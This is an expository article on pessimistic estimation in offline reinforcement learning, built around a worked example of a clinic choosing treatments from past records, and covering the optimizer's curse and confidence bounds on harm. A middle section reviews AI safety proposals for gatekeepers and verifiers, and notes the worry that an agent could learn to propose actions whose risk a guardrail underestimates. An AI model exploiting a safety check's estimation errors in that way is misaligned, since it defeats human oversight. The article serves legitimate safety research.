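# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning as a correction for selecting plans on estimated value and estimated harm

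## Choosing a plan from recorded data under a limit on harm

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, with no new trials. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns by taking actions, observing what follows and adjusting. Such trials can be dangerous or expensive in medicine or driving, where records of what people have done are often plentiful. But a record shows the results only of actions that somebody took, and any improvement on past practice has to depart from it somewhere. Many methods therefore use pessimism, lowering the estimated value of each action before choosing, by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. The same reasoning suggests raising each estimate of harm by an amount that grows with its uncertainty before comparing it with the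 permitted limit.

### A clinic and its files

Suppose a clinic has ten years of files on patients with high blood pressure and wants a better rule for choosing their treatment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, uses health care as one of its examples because letting a half-trained program experiment on patients is unacceptable, while treatment histories that include physicians' choices already exist.

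The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process. Its *states* are the patient's possible conditions at a visit, as recorded in the file (blood pressure, laboratory results, current drugs), and its *actions* are the available treatments. For every state *s* and action *a*, transition probabilities give the chance of each next state *s′*. A *reward* scores each visit, say 1 if the blood pressure is under control and 0 if not, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the patient's earlier history. This assumption fits imperfectly when tests reveal only part of a patient's condition, as they do in medicine, and Levine and colleagues suggest that a partially observed version of the model may suit medicine better.

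A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. The physicians' habits over those ten years amount to a policy, which researchers call the behaviour policy, and the clinic wants another with a higher expected total discounted reward. A *plan* is any policy or course of action being considered for selection.

Comparing treatments requires some measure of where each one leads in the long run. The *Q-value* of a state and an action is the expected total future reward from taking that action in that state and following a given policy afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

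Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of Q(s′, a′) over the possible next states s′)

where a′ is the action that the policy picks in s′. The Bellman update turns the equation into a procedure: compute the right-hand side from the current estimates, and let the result replace the old estimate on the left. Take a patient whose pressure is still too high, and consider a higher dose. The reward for this visit is 0. Suppose that the dose brings the pressure under control by the next visit with probability 0.7, that the current estimates put future reward at 5 from there and at 3 otherwise, and that γ is 0.9. The updated Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3), or 3.96. With exact transition probabilities, repeating the update over all states and actions brings the estimates to the true Q-values, whatever the starting numbers were. A variant, Q-learning, looks for the best policy directly by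 taking a′ to be the action with the highest current estimate in s′.

The clinic does not know the transition probabilities, so it estimates the expectation in the update by averaging over a list of recorded visits. Each record gives a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The clinic begins treating patients with the new policy only after the learning is over.

### Coverage

Suppose that, for one type of patient, the files contain 400 visits where the physician used the standard drug and 3 where she tried a newer one. If both drugs work 70% of the time, the standard error of the observed success rate (the typical size of its chance deviation) is about 2 percentage points for the standard drug and 26 for the newer one. The newer drug has about a one in three chance of succeeding at all 3 visits.

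*Coverage* is the amount of recorded data on the situations and actions to which a plan would lead, and three visits is more than real files usually contain. When a state includes a dozen measurements, most exact combinations of state and action never occur in the files. A neural network trained on the files will still return a Q-value for each of these combinations, but that value is mostly extrapolated from other patients on other drugs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner tends to correct an inflated estimate because it tries the drug and sees the result. An offline learner can't try the drug, and the files have no record of the result to correct the estimate.

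Thin coverage also gets worse over time. A policy that changes the first treatment sends patients into conditions the physicians seldom saw, so its later choices rest on even less evidence. Levine and colleagues illustrate the effect with a result on imitation, in a setting easier than the clinic's because every recorded state is labeled with the correct action. If a policy trained on those labels errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones, the best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the learner can also run its own policy and get labels for the states it reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε. For 20 visits and an error rate of 1%, that is 4 mistakes against 0.2, ignoring constant factors. The first bound is larger because one mistake can carry the policy into unfamiliar states, where the 1% error rate no longer holds, and it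 may stay among them until the end.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, add that extrapolation error spreads from one update to the next, because each estimate depends on the estimates for the next state. Much of the earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that the record covers all states and actions to some minimum degree, but Jin and colleagues point out that real datasets often don't. They assume only that the record comes from the same decision process in which the new policy will act. In the clinic's case, this means that future patients respond to treatment as past ones did.

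### Cost and the risk limit

Suppose the clinic also records the days that each patient spends in hospital because of side effects. Such a measure of harm is a *cost*. Keeping it apart from the reward matters, since in a single combined score enough benefit could offset any amount of harm. The constrained problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that respect a *risk limit*, a stated ceiling on harm. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, give the common offline form, which in words is:

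maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ κ and distance from the behaviour policy ≤ a set tolerance

Here κ is the limit on cost. The condition on distance keeps the new policy close to recorded practice, where coverage is better.

A limit on expected harm can't distinguish between plans that have the same average but spread the harm differently across patients. Suppose the clinic sets a threshold of 5 hospital days per patient per year. Under plan A, half the patients spend 2 days in hospital and the rest none. Under plan B, one patient in twenty spends 20 days there and the rest none. Both plans average 1 day per patient, so both satisfy a limit of 1 expected day, but 5% of patients exceed the 5-day threshold under plan B and none do under plan A. To tell the plans apart, the clinic needs a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, such as a maximum 1% chance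 that a patient spends more than 5 days in hospital in a year.

A probability limit can allow rare but very long hospital stays. For example, a plan that puts one patient in 200 in hospital for 200 days would satisfy it, although the expected harm is again 1 day per patient. The two kinds of limit are loosely related. Because the number of days can't be negative, an average of 1 day means that at most one patient in five can reach 5 days (Markov's inequality). The limits coincide when harm is counted as 1 if a particular event happens during treatment and 0 if it does not, because the expected harm, without discounting, is then the probability of the event.

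Keswani and colleagues prefer a stricter requirement because a limit on expected total harm does not address violations at individual states. They call a state feasible if some policy, starting from it, satisfies the safety constraint at every later step, and they try to learn from the data which states are feasible. The coverage problem also affects these estimates of harm. The researchers warn that if the search for the least hazardous action includes actions absent from the data, the hazard estimates will be too low.

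### Randomness and ignorance

People use the word "uncertainty" for two things that call for different remedies. One is randomness in outcomes. If the clinic knew for certain that a drug causes a dangerous reaction in 5% of patients, it still could not tell whether the next patient will be among them, and no amount of further data would bring the 5% down. The other is uncertainty about the estimate. Suppose 20 patients have taken the drug and none has reacted. Taking the observed rate at face value puts the risk at zero, but a drug with a true risk of 5% produces such a clean record 36% of the time, and a 95% upper bound on the risk is about 14%. After 2,000 patients, the observed rate will usually lie within about one percentage point of the truth. (The vocabulary of the field is unhelpful here. What Jin and colleagues call "intrinsic uncertainty" arises from poor coverage of the best policy's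 path, and so belongs with uncertainty about the estimate.)

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which an agent chose up to 25 times among ten options with unknown rewards. Any reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the run. A guardrail blocked every option whose probability of explosion exceeded a set level. In one version the guardrail used the true probabilities, which no real system would have, so the remaining explosions came from chance and not from estimation error. At a level of 0.1, explosions still ended many runs. If each of 25 choices carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. More data could not have helped, because the probabilities were already exact. A lower level or a limit on the run as a whole would help. To keep the risk of the whole run to 10%, each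 of the 25 choices could carry only about 0.4%.

Pessimism accounts for uncertainty by adding a margin to the estimated harm or subtracting one from the estimated value. The margin is often based on a confidence bound and shrinks as data accumulate. Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is true. Averaging the members' forecasts of harm can let the majority outvote the member who is right, whereas the highest forecast cannot be below the true probability. Since real theories differ in plausibility, Bengio and colleagues propose considering only those that remain reasonably credible given the data. The resulting bound holds with a stated probability, provided that the true theory was among the original candidates. The bound can also be far above the true risk, and they list controlling this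 overcaution as an open problem.

### Proposals to admit AI plans below a risk limit

AI safety has a problem similar to the clinic's. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss the dangerous cases. It proposes adding three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the model to check that the system meets the specification. In the clinic, these would be the transition probabilities, the cost with its limit, and the calculation that compares a plan's cost with the limit.

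The guarantee may be a proof that violations never occur or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and place a sound bound, one that the true probability never exceeds, at level 9. Any such bound is relative to the world model, so they want the model to represent its own uncertainty, including Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign trustworthy probabilities. In a simple case they give, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this lower bound is about 90%.

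Bengio and colleagues follow up on this proposal with a guardrail, which they restate in terms of a Markov decision process. Here, a theory is a set of transition probabilities, the data are recorded transitions, and the harm probability of an action is the chance that it leads to a harmful state.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) turned the proposal into a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. The programme centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would have to prove, for example, an upper bound on the probability of seriously unsafe consequences before another AI system could act. It also planned to train policies to perform well within the guarantees, with a more cautious backup policy for when verification fails.

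In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that the agency's programme has since cancelled its machine-learning part and moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification, because AI had advanced faster than expected. She also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. A specification can still be an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes designs that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability.

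All these schemes set a ceiling on estimated harm and search for useful plans beneath it, and the search can select for errors in the estimate. Bengio and colleagues worry that an agent might learn to propose exactly those actions whose risk the estimator gets wrong. Even without such learning, wherever riskier plans also tend to be more useful, picking the most useful plan that passes the check will favour plans that passed because their harm was underestimated. This effect is related to what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

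## Why the selected plan looks better and safer than it is

An option chosen for its high estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average to zero if the analysis were repeated many times. An analyst who picks the highest of several estimates should expect some disappointment, because a lucky error helps an option come out on top, while one who settles on an option before estimating its value should expect none on average.

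### The optimizer's curse

Let each option *i* have a true value μ(i), the value that an analysis with unlimited time and money would find, and an unbiased estimate V(i). The analyst picks the option *s* with the highest estimate. Her disappointment is V(s) − μ(s), and the claim is that its expected value is never negative. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *b* be the option that is truly best. Then V(s) ≥ V(b), because *s* has the highest estimate, and μ(s) ≤ μ(b), because *b* has the highest true value. Subtracting gives

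V(s) − μ(s) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

Option *b* does not depend on the data, so the right-hand side averages zero and the left-hand side must average at least zero.

In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options are each worth zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, and it is proportional to the standard error. If the clinic tries ten drugs on 84 patients each, and every drug controls blood pressure in 70% of patients, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the winner's observed success rate will average about 78%.

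Equal true values are the worst case, because then the errors alone decide the winner. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in their simulation made the curse appear to shrink faster than it does as Δ grows. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the right figures. With Δ = 1, a gap of one standard error between neighbours, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. With Δ = 2 it is 0.21 rather than 0.05. Ben-Haim's notes reprint the old numbers.

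Errors that all options share do less damage. If a faulty blood pressure cuff makes every drug look better by the same amount, the clinic overestimates each drug's benefit but still chooses the same drug.

The same thing happens in reverse when a buyer picks the lowest cost estimate. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, studied 5,610 highway projects in California, where the state usually hired the lowest bidder. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion. To separate selection from general optimism, they used the 131 projects with a single bid, which involved no selection. They attribute about 67% of the overrun to selection (95% confidence interval 49% to 82%) and about 24% to bids being too low in general. These shares assume that a bid is a noisy estimate of what the state would finally pay that contractor. But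 contractors also set their bids to win, and the final cost is known only for the winning bids.

### A limit works as a filter

The clinic wants the most useful plan whose estimated harm is within the limit, not the least harmful plan. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) describes this rule for treatment strategies with a budget. It points out that strategies with underestimated costs are overrepresented among those that pass, even when each estimate is unbiased. The paper treats this as an instance of the optimizer's curse, but the mechanism differs in that testing a single plan against a limit is enough to produce it, without any competition between plans.

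Suppose that a plan causes a serious reaction in 6% of patients and the limit is 5%. The clinic's estimate is unbiased, with a normally distributed error and a standard error of 2 points, which is roughly what data on 140 patients would give. The plan passes if its estimate is at most 5%, half a standard error below the truth, which happens 31% of the time. Its estimate averages 3.7% when it passes and 7.0% when it fails. So when this plan passes, it typically appears to be more than a point under the limit, though it is actually a point over.

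The size of the error depends on the true harm, as the same calculation shows for other plans:

| True harm | Chance of passing a 5% limit | Average estimate when the plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 84% | 2.4% |
| 4% | 69% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 50% | 3.4% |
| 6% | 31% | 3.7% |
| 8% | 7% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 4.4% |

Among plans that pass, the average estimated harm rises only from 2.4% to 4.4% while the true harm more than triples. The most dangerous plans seldom pass, but when they do, their harm is underestimated the most.

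Adding an ordinary confidence interval after selection does not fix this. Statisticians know the problem from the publication of significant results, where the estimates that pass the significance test are too large. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that the relative bias grows as the chance of passing falls, and that the usual interval contains the truth less often than its stated rate when that chance is under 50%. The clinic's 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 3.9 points. When the 6% plan passes, the interval contains the true figure 92% of the time. For the 8% plan, this falls to 63%. For the 10% plan it is zero, because a passing estimate is at most 5%, so its interval ends no higher than 8.9%.

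*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the counterpart for value, the systematic overvaluation of options accepted because their estimated value exceeds a threshold.

### When riskier plans are more useful

The filter lets some bad plans through, and choosing the most useful plan that passed can turn an occasional error into a regular one. Suppose the clinic has twenty candidate plans, ten with a true harm of 4% and ten with 6%. The harm estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2 points, and the clinic knows exactly how useful each plan is. If usefulness is unrelated to harm, the selected plan breaks the 5% limit about 30% of the time. If every 6% plan is more useful than every 4% plan (because of stronger doses, say), the clinic will choose a 6% plan whenever at least one of the ten passes. That happens 97.5% of the time, even though each 6% plan on its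 own would probably fail the check.

Adding candidates inflates the winner's estimated value, but it usually also raises the value the clinic actually gets. It has no such benefit for safety, because each added plan whose true harm is above the limit might pass if its harm is underestimated. If usefulness is estimated too, the optimizer's curse applies to the plans that pass, so the clinic ends up with a plan that looks both safer and more useful than it is.

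Both effects favour plans with thin data coverage. For harm, the 6% plan would pass 2% of the time if its estimate had a standard error of 0.5 points, and 42% of the time if the standard error were 5 points. For value, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example with twenty options. Ten vary a good deal in true value and have accurate estimates, while the other ten have similar true values and very noisy estimates. The best option is probably in the accurate group, but the highest estimate will come from the noisy group much more often.

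A search can also create estimation errors as it runs. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that aggressive optimisation moves a system away from the regions where its estimates are reliable, which leaves more error for the optimiser to exploit. In constrained learning, underestimates of harm can accumulate from one update to the next.

### Correcting the reported number

One remedy keeps the choice and corrects its estimate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) does this for decisions that minimise average cost in a dataset, where the reported cost is too low on average for the same reason as above. The clinic could instead use the bootstrap. It would draw many artificial datasets from its own records, repeat the selection on each, and measure how far the selected drug's estimated success rate exceeds that drug's rate in the original records. It would then subtract the average gap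 from its original estimate. Or it could choose a drug using half the files and estimate its success rate on the other half. Splitting the files removes the bias in simple comparisons like this one, though *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which bias remains.

The best correction depends on what the estimate is for. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two errors, both called the "winner's curse". Suppose drug A truly works for 70% of patients and drug B for 66%, but the estimates are 68% for A and 73% for B, so the clinic picks B. The *selective* winner's curse compares the winner's estimate with its own true value, giving 73 − 66 = 7 points. The *global* winner's curse compares the winner's estimate with the true value of the best drug, giving 73 − 70 = 3 points. The 4-point difference between the two errors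 is the *regret*, which is what patients lose because the clinic picked B instead of A. Regret depends only on which drug the clinic picks, so correcting B's estimate after the choice can't reduce it.

Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 people, 20,000 times for each setting. Cross-fitting, which splits the data in half and then swaps the roles of the halves, was best at removing the selective bias when the treatments were equal or close. Leaving the estimate uncorrected worked best when one treatment was much better than the other. They recommend other methods for interval estimates. The plug-in rule, which picks the treatment with the highest raw estimate, had the lowest regret throughout. Methods that choose on half the data pick the wrong treatment more often. With 50 people per treatment and a true difference of half a standard deviation,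 the expected regret from their formula is 0.003 standard deviations when choosing on the full data and 0.019 when choosing on half.

That result supports the plug-in rule less than it seems to. The simulations gave every treatment the same number of people. When the numbers are equal, adjusting for uncertainty hardly changes the ranking, so a better selection rule could gain little. Recorded decisions are seldom so balanced. The study also didn't include keeping harm within a limit among its goals.

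A limit also makes correction after the fact harder. If the corrected harm of the selected plan is above 5%, the clinic has to drop the plan and take another, so the correction becomes part of the selection rule. The clinic would also need to know how much to add to the estimated harm. In the table above, the right amount ranges from 0.6 points for the 3% plan to 5.6 for the 10% plan, and the clinic doesn't know which plan it has. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves that, once an estimate has passed a significance threshold, no formula applied to the same data is unbiased for every possible true value. Data from new patients would give an unbiased estimate for the selected plan. But if the clinic applies the 5% limit again to an equally large new sample, the 6% plan still passes both checks almost 10% of the time.

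### Shrinking estimates before selection

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to adjust every estimate before choosing, by combining it with what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose that the true harms of plans like those on the clinic's list are spread normally around a mean *m* with standard deviation σ, and that an estimate has standard error τ. The average true harm, given the estimate, is

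shrunk estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × m, where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The noisier the estimate, the closer it moves to *m*. If such plans average 8% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the standard error is also 2 points, then *w* is one half. An estimate of 3.7% becomes 5.9% and exceeds the limit. A plan now needs a raw estimate of 2% or less to pass.

Shrinking the estimates removes the expected disappointment entirely if the prior and the description of the errors are correct. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö restate the proof in a general form. Given any data the analyst might see, each option's true value equals its shrunk estimate on average. The choice depends only on the data, so learning which option won adds no information beyond what the shrunk estimate already includes. The argument applies to filtering plans as well as to picking the one with the highest estimate, and it needs no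 adjustment for the number of plans.

Shrinkage alone is therefore enough if the prior is correct and the clinic only needs the harm of the plans it approves to average no more than 5%. But with the numbers above, a plan whose shrunk estimate is exactly 5% has an even chance of being over the limit, and a 16% chance of a true harm above 6.4%. To be confident that each plan it approves is within the limit, the clinic would have to compare a high percentile of the plan's possible harm with the limit, which is a form of pessimism.

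A wrong prior can be worse than no prior. If the clinic believes that such plans average 4% harm when they really average 8%, it will shrink an estimate of 6% to 5% and approve the plan. A plan whose true rate of harm is 6% then passes half the time, compared with 31% of the time without a prior. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because somebody has to supply these distributions. The clinic might base them on past plans, but those are a poor guide to plans that an optimiser found by searching for low estimates of harm.

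Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the options and pull each estimate towards the average. Berman and colleagues found that this often gave the smallest squared error, but they warn that the prior is hard to estimate from a few options and that the method lowers the estimate too much for an option far better than the rest. When the estimates are of harm, the method can likewise lower the estimate too much for one dangerous plan because the other plans are mild.

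### Pessimism before selection

Pessimism also changes the estimates before the choice, but it only ever lowers estimated value and raises estimated harm. Shrinkage can instead raise a low estimate of value or lower a high estimate of harm, so the two methods can rank options differently. Suppose that success rates for drugs of a certain kind average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Drug A has an estimated rate of 60% with a standard error of 2 points, and drug B an estimated 72% with a standard error of 10. Shrinkage gives 59.6% for A and 61% for B, so B ranks higher. A 95% lower confidence bound subtracts 1.645 standard errors, which leaves 56.7% for A and 55.6% for B, so A ranks higher. If the prior is right, B is the better bet on average, since it may turn out to be very good. The lower bound does not account for that possibility or use the prior.

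Ben-Haim reaches a similar rule by asking how much each option's estimate could be too high before its true value fell below a required level. If the clinic requires 50%, A's estimate could be too high by 5 standard errors and B's by only 2.2. If it requires 58%, the limits are 1 and 1.4, so B is more robust.

When all estimates are equally uncertain, a margin doesn't change which option has the highest value, because it lowers them all by the same amount. But it still affects which options meet a fixed limit on harm. The second rule in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* uses a margin proportional to the uncertainty of the estimated cost. If the clinic adds 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3 points, to each estimate of harm, only plans with a raw estimate of 1.7% or less will pass. The 6% plan then passes 1.6% of the time instead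 of 31%. The clinic also rejects more good plans, since one with a true harm of 3% passes only 26% of the time instead of 84%.

The margin makes wrong approvals rare, but it does not make the estimates of approved plans accurate. In the few cases where the 6% plan passes, its raw estimate averages about 1%. A wrong approval also becomes more likely as the list of plans grows. If ten independent plans each have a true harm barely above 5%, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 40%. If these ten are the most useful plans on the list, the clinic will choose one of them whenever any passes.

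Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish between a bound on cost that holds with high probability for each decision separately and one that holds with high probability for all decisions at once. Only the second kind limits the probability of the optimizer's curse. They also argue that a single margin added to every estimate tends to be larger than necessary, because the general formulas for its size are loose. They instead judge each decision by its worst expected cost over a set of probability distributions close to the data, so the allowance for error varies with the decision.

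## Lower confidence bounds on value

A lower confidence bound on value is an estimate minus a margin, set so that the true value has at most a stated small probability of lying below the bound. The simplest pessimistic rule is to compute this bound for every option and pick the option with the highest bound.

### Fifty-one drugs

Suppose the clinic's files contain 1,000 records of a standard drug that works for 60% of patients, and two records for each of fifty newer drugs that each work for 40%. The reward is 1 if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't. Each newer drug has a 16% chance of working both times, so the chance that at least one of the fifty has a perfect record is 1 − 0.84⁵⁰, or 99.98%. On average, eight do. The plug-in rule therefore almost always picks a drug with an estimated success rate of 100% and a true rate of 40%.

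Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give a pessimistic rule for problems of this kind. From each observed success rate it subtracts the margin

b = √( log(2k/δ) / (2n) )

where *n* is the number of records of the drug, *k* is the number of drugs and δ is the total permitted probability of error. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality: the average of *n* independent results between 0 and 1 misses its true mean by *b* or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nb²). Each drug gets an equal share δ/k of the permitted error, so the chance that any of the *k* margins is too small is at most δ. The bounds are therefore simultaneous, meaning that they are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ.

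With 51 drugs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.06 for the standard drug and 1.38 for each newer drug. If the standard drug's observed rate is 60%, its lower bound is 0.54. A newer drug with a perfect record has a lower bound of 1 − 1.38 = −0.38, so the rule picks the standard drug.

Requiring all the bounds to hold at once widens the margins only a little, because they depend on the number of drugs only through a logarithm. The standard drug's margin would be 0.04 if it were the only drug, and 0.08 if there were 5,100. A newer drug can still be chosen once it has more data, and 18 successes in 18 patients would be just enough to raise its bound above the standard drug's.

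The rule also limits how much the clinic can lose by its choice. If all the margins hold, the best drug's true success rate is at most twice its margin above its lower bound. The selected drug's lower bound is at least as high, and its true rate is no lower than that bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the *best* drug, or 12 percentage points here, however few records the other fifty drugs have.

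### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the rule to sequences of decisions. In their setting a patient makes a fixed number of visits, *H*, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each and no discounting. If the clinic knew the transition probabilities, it could start from the last visit and work backwards, a method known as value iteration. The pessimistic version replaces the unknown quantities with estimates and subtracts a penalty Γ:

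1. Set the value of every state after the last visit to 0.
2. For the current visit, estimate the Bellman update for each state and action from the records, using the values from the previous round.
3. Subtract Γ(s, a), which is larger where the records are thin.
4. Raise negative results to 0 and cap the others at the number of visits left, because the total reward can't lie outside that range.
5. In each state, pick the action with the highest result, and let that result be the value of the state.
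6. Go back one visit and repeat from step 2.

Each round starts from the pessimistic values of the one before, so a shortage of data late in treatment also lowers the value of earlier choices. Suppose a first treatment sends half the patients into a familiar state with a value of 0.65 and the other half into a state so rare in the files that its value after the penalty is 0. Even if the treatment itself has hundreds of records, its value apart from any immediate reward is at most 0.5 × 0.65, or about 0.33.

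The penalty Γ(s, a) must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it bounds the error in the estimated update for every state, action and visit at once. Jin and colleagues call such a penalty an uncertainty quantifier. Proving that a penalty qualifies is harder than in the one-step case, because the values of the next states come from the same records as the estimate of which state a patient enters next.

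They prove it for linear Markov decision processes, in which expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of *d* known features of the state and action. The penalty there is

Γ(s, a) = β √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

where φ is the vector of features of (s, a), Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded visits, and β grows in proportion to *d* and *H*, apart from a logarithm. If every pair of state and action has a feature of its own, the penalty reduces to β/√(n + 1), with *n* the number of records of that pair. If pairs share features, the penalty can be small even for a combination that never occurs in the files, provided that other records cover its features.

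Online learners add the same expression to estimated value as a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. Jin and colleagues subtract it as a penalty because an offline learner can't test the actions it overrates.

### Where the loss comes from

The selected policy's loss is the value it gives up compared with the best policy. Jin and colleagues split this loss into three parts. Let ι(s, a) be the amount by which the learner's Q-value falls short of the true Bellman update, so that a negative ι means an overestimate. In expectation,

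loss = −(total ι along the selected policy's path) + (total ι along the best policy's path) + optimization error

The first part, called spurious correlation, is the overestimation of the actions that the selected policy takes. This is the optimizer's curse over several steps. The second part, intrinsic uncertainty, is the underestimation of the best policy's actions. Unbiased errors can average out in this part because the best policy does not depend on the data. The optimization error is the amount by which the learner's Q-values favour the best policy's actions over the selected ones. It can't be positive if the learner always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

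For the 51 drugs, with an observed rate of 60% for the standard drug, the three parts are:

| | Plug-in rule | Lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation of the selected drug | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Underestimation of the best drug | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Estimate of the best drug minus estimate of the selected drug | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.00 |

With a valid penalty, the first part is never positive. The estimated update is at most Γ above the true one, so subtracting Γ gives a Q-value no higher than the true update. Raising negative results to 0 preserves this bound because the true update is never negative. The bound holds for every state and action, so it holds along whatever path the search selects.

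The second part gets larger in return. A Q-value can now be too low by as much as 2Γ, once because of the original error and once because of the penalty. Adding up the parts gives the main result, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

loss ≤ 2 × (expected total of Γ along the best policy's path)

The coverage of other policies matters only through its effect on the size of Γ. In the linear case, if the files' coverage of the best policy's path grows in proportion to the number of recorded patients, this limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so halving it takes about four times as many patients.

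### A lower bound for the selected policy

The clinic can't compute this limit, because it doesn't know which policy is best. But it can compute the pessimistic value of the policy it selected, which is a lower bound on what that policy will achieve.

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets*, give a short argument that applies to one-step problems. The clinic collects every model of the rewards that is plausible given the data, then assigns each policy a pessimistic value, which is the lowest value it has under any of these models. If the true model is among them, no policy can do worse than its pessimistic value, however many policies the clinic compares and whichever one it picks. In the example, the clinic can report that the selected drug works for at least 54% of patients, whereas under the plug-in rule it would report 100%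 for a drug that works for 40%.

The bound is valid whatever rule the clinic uses to select a policy, because all the bounds hold at once. The same calculation would give a valid bound for the plug-in rule's choice, but that bound is below zero, so it is uninformative. The pessimistic rule adds a search for the policy with the highest lower bound. An upper bound on harm is also valid for the selected plan if it holds for all plans at once.

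The 5% error rate is an average over all the datasets the clinic might have had, so it need not apply to each possible winner. If the newer drugs had twenty records each, one could occasionally win by luck. Its lower bound would then be above the standard drug's lower bound, which is typically about 0.54, even though the newer drug's true rate was 0.40. So the bound would almost always be wrong when a newer drug won, but a newer drug would very rarely win.

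### What the files have to cover

The plug-in rule requires more from the data. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) traces this to a difference between underestimation and overestimation. It proves that any learner that picks the policy with the highest estimate has a loss of at most the sum of two terms. To get the first, add each policy's shortfall from the best policy to the amount by which its value is underestimated, and take the smallest total. The second is the largest overestimation of any policy. A single good policy with a reasonably accurate estimate keeps the first term small, but one badly overestimated policy is enough to make the second large.

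Let u(π) be the uncertainty about the value of policy π, and let the learner subtract α times this uncertainty, where α = 0 is the plug-in rule and α = 1 is full pessimism. The limit becomes

loss ≤ min over π of [shortfall of π + (1 + α) u(π)] + (1 − α) × (largest u of any policy)

With α = 0, the clinic needs data on every policy to keep the limit low. With α = 1, the last term disappears, and the limit for the 51 drugs falls from 1.44, which is meaningless for a success rate, to 0.12. When all policies are equally uncertain, α drops out of the formula, which is consistent with the good results of the plug-in rule in Berman and colleagues' simulations. Increasing α never raises the limit, although Buckman and colleagues say the best setting generally lies between the extremes.

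A high limit does not prove that the plug-in rule will do badly on an ordinary problem, but Buckman and colleagues argue that it usually will. They reason that most policies are bad and most have little data, so a policy chosen because its value was overestimated is probably bad. This reasoning depends on good policies being rare among those with little data, which is plausible for a robot's random movements but less so for drugs that have already passed clinical trials.

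Their first experiments used a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. In one test, they kept the data at 2,000 recorded moves and varied the policy that collected them from random to optimal. In another, they varied the amount of data from 1 to 200,000 moves. The trends matched the theory. Plug-in learning depended on varied, exploratory data, while a learner that penalised uncertainty could also use data from near-optimal policies.

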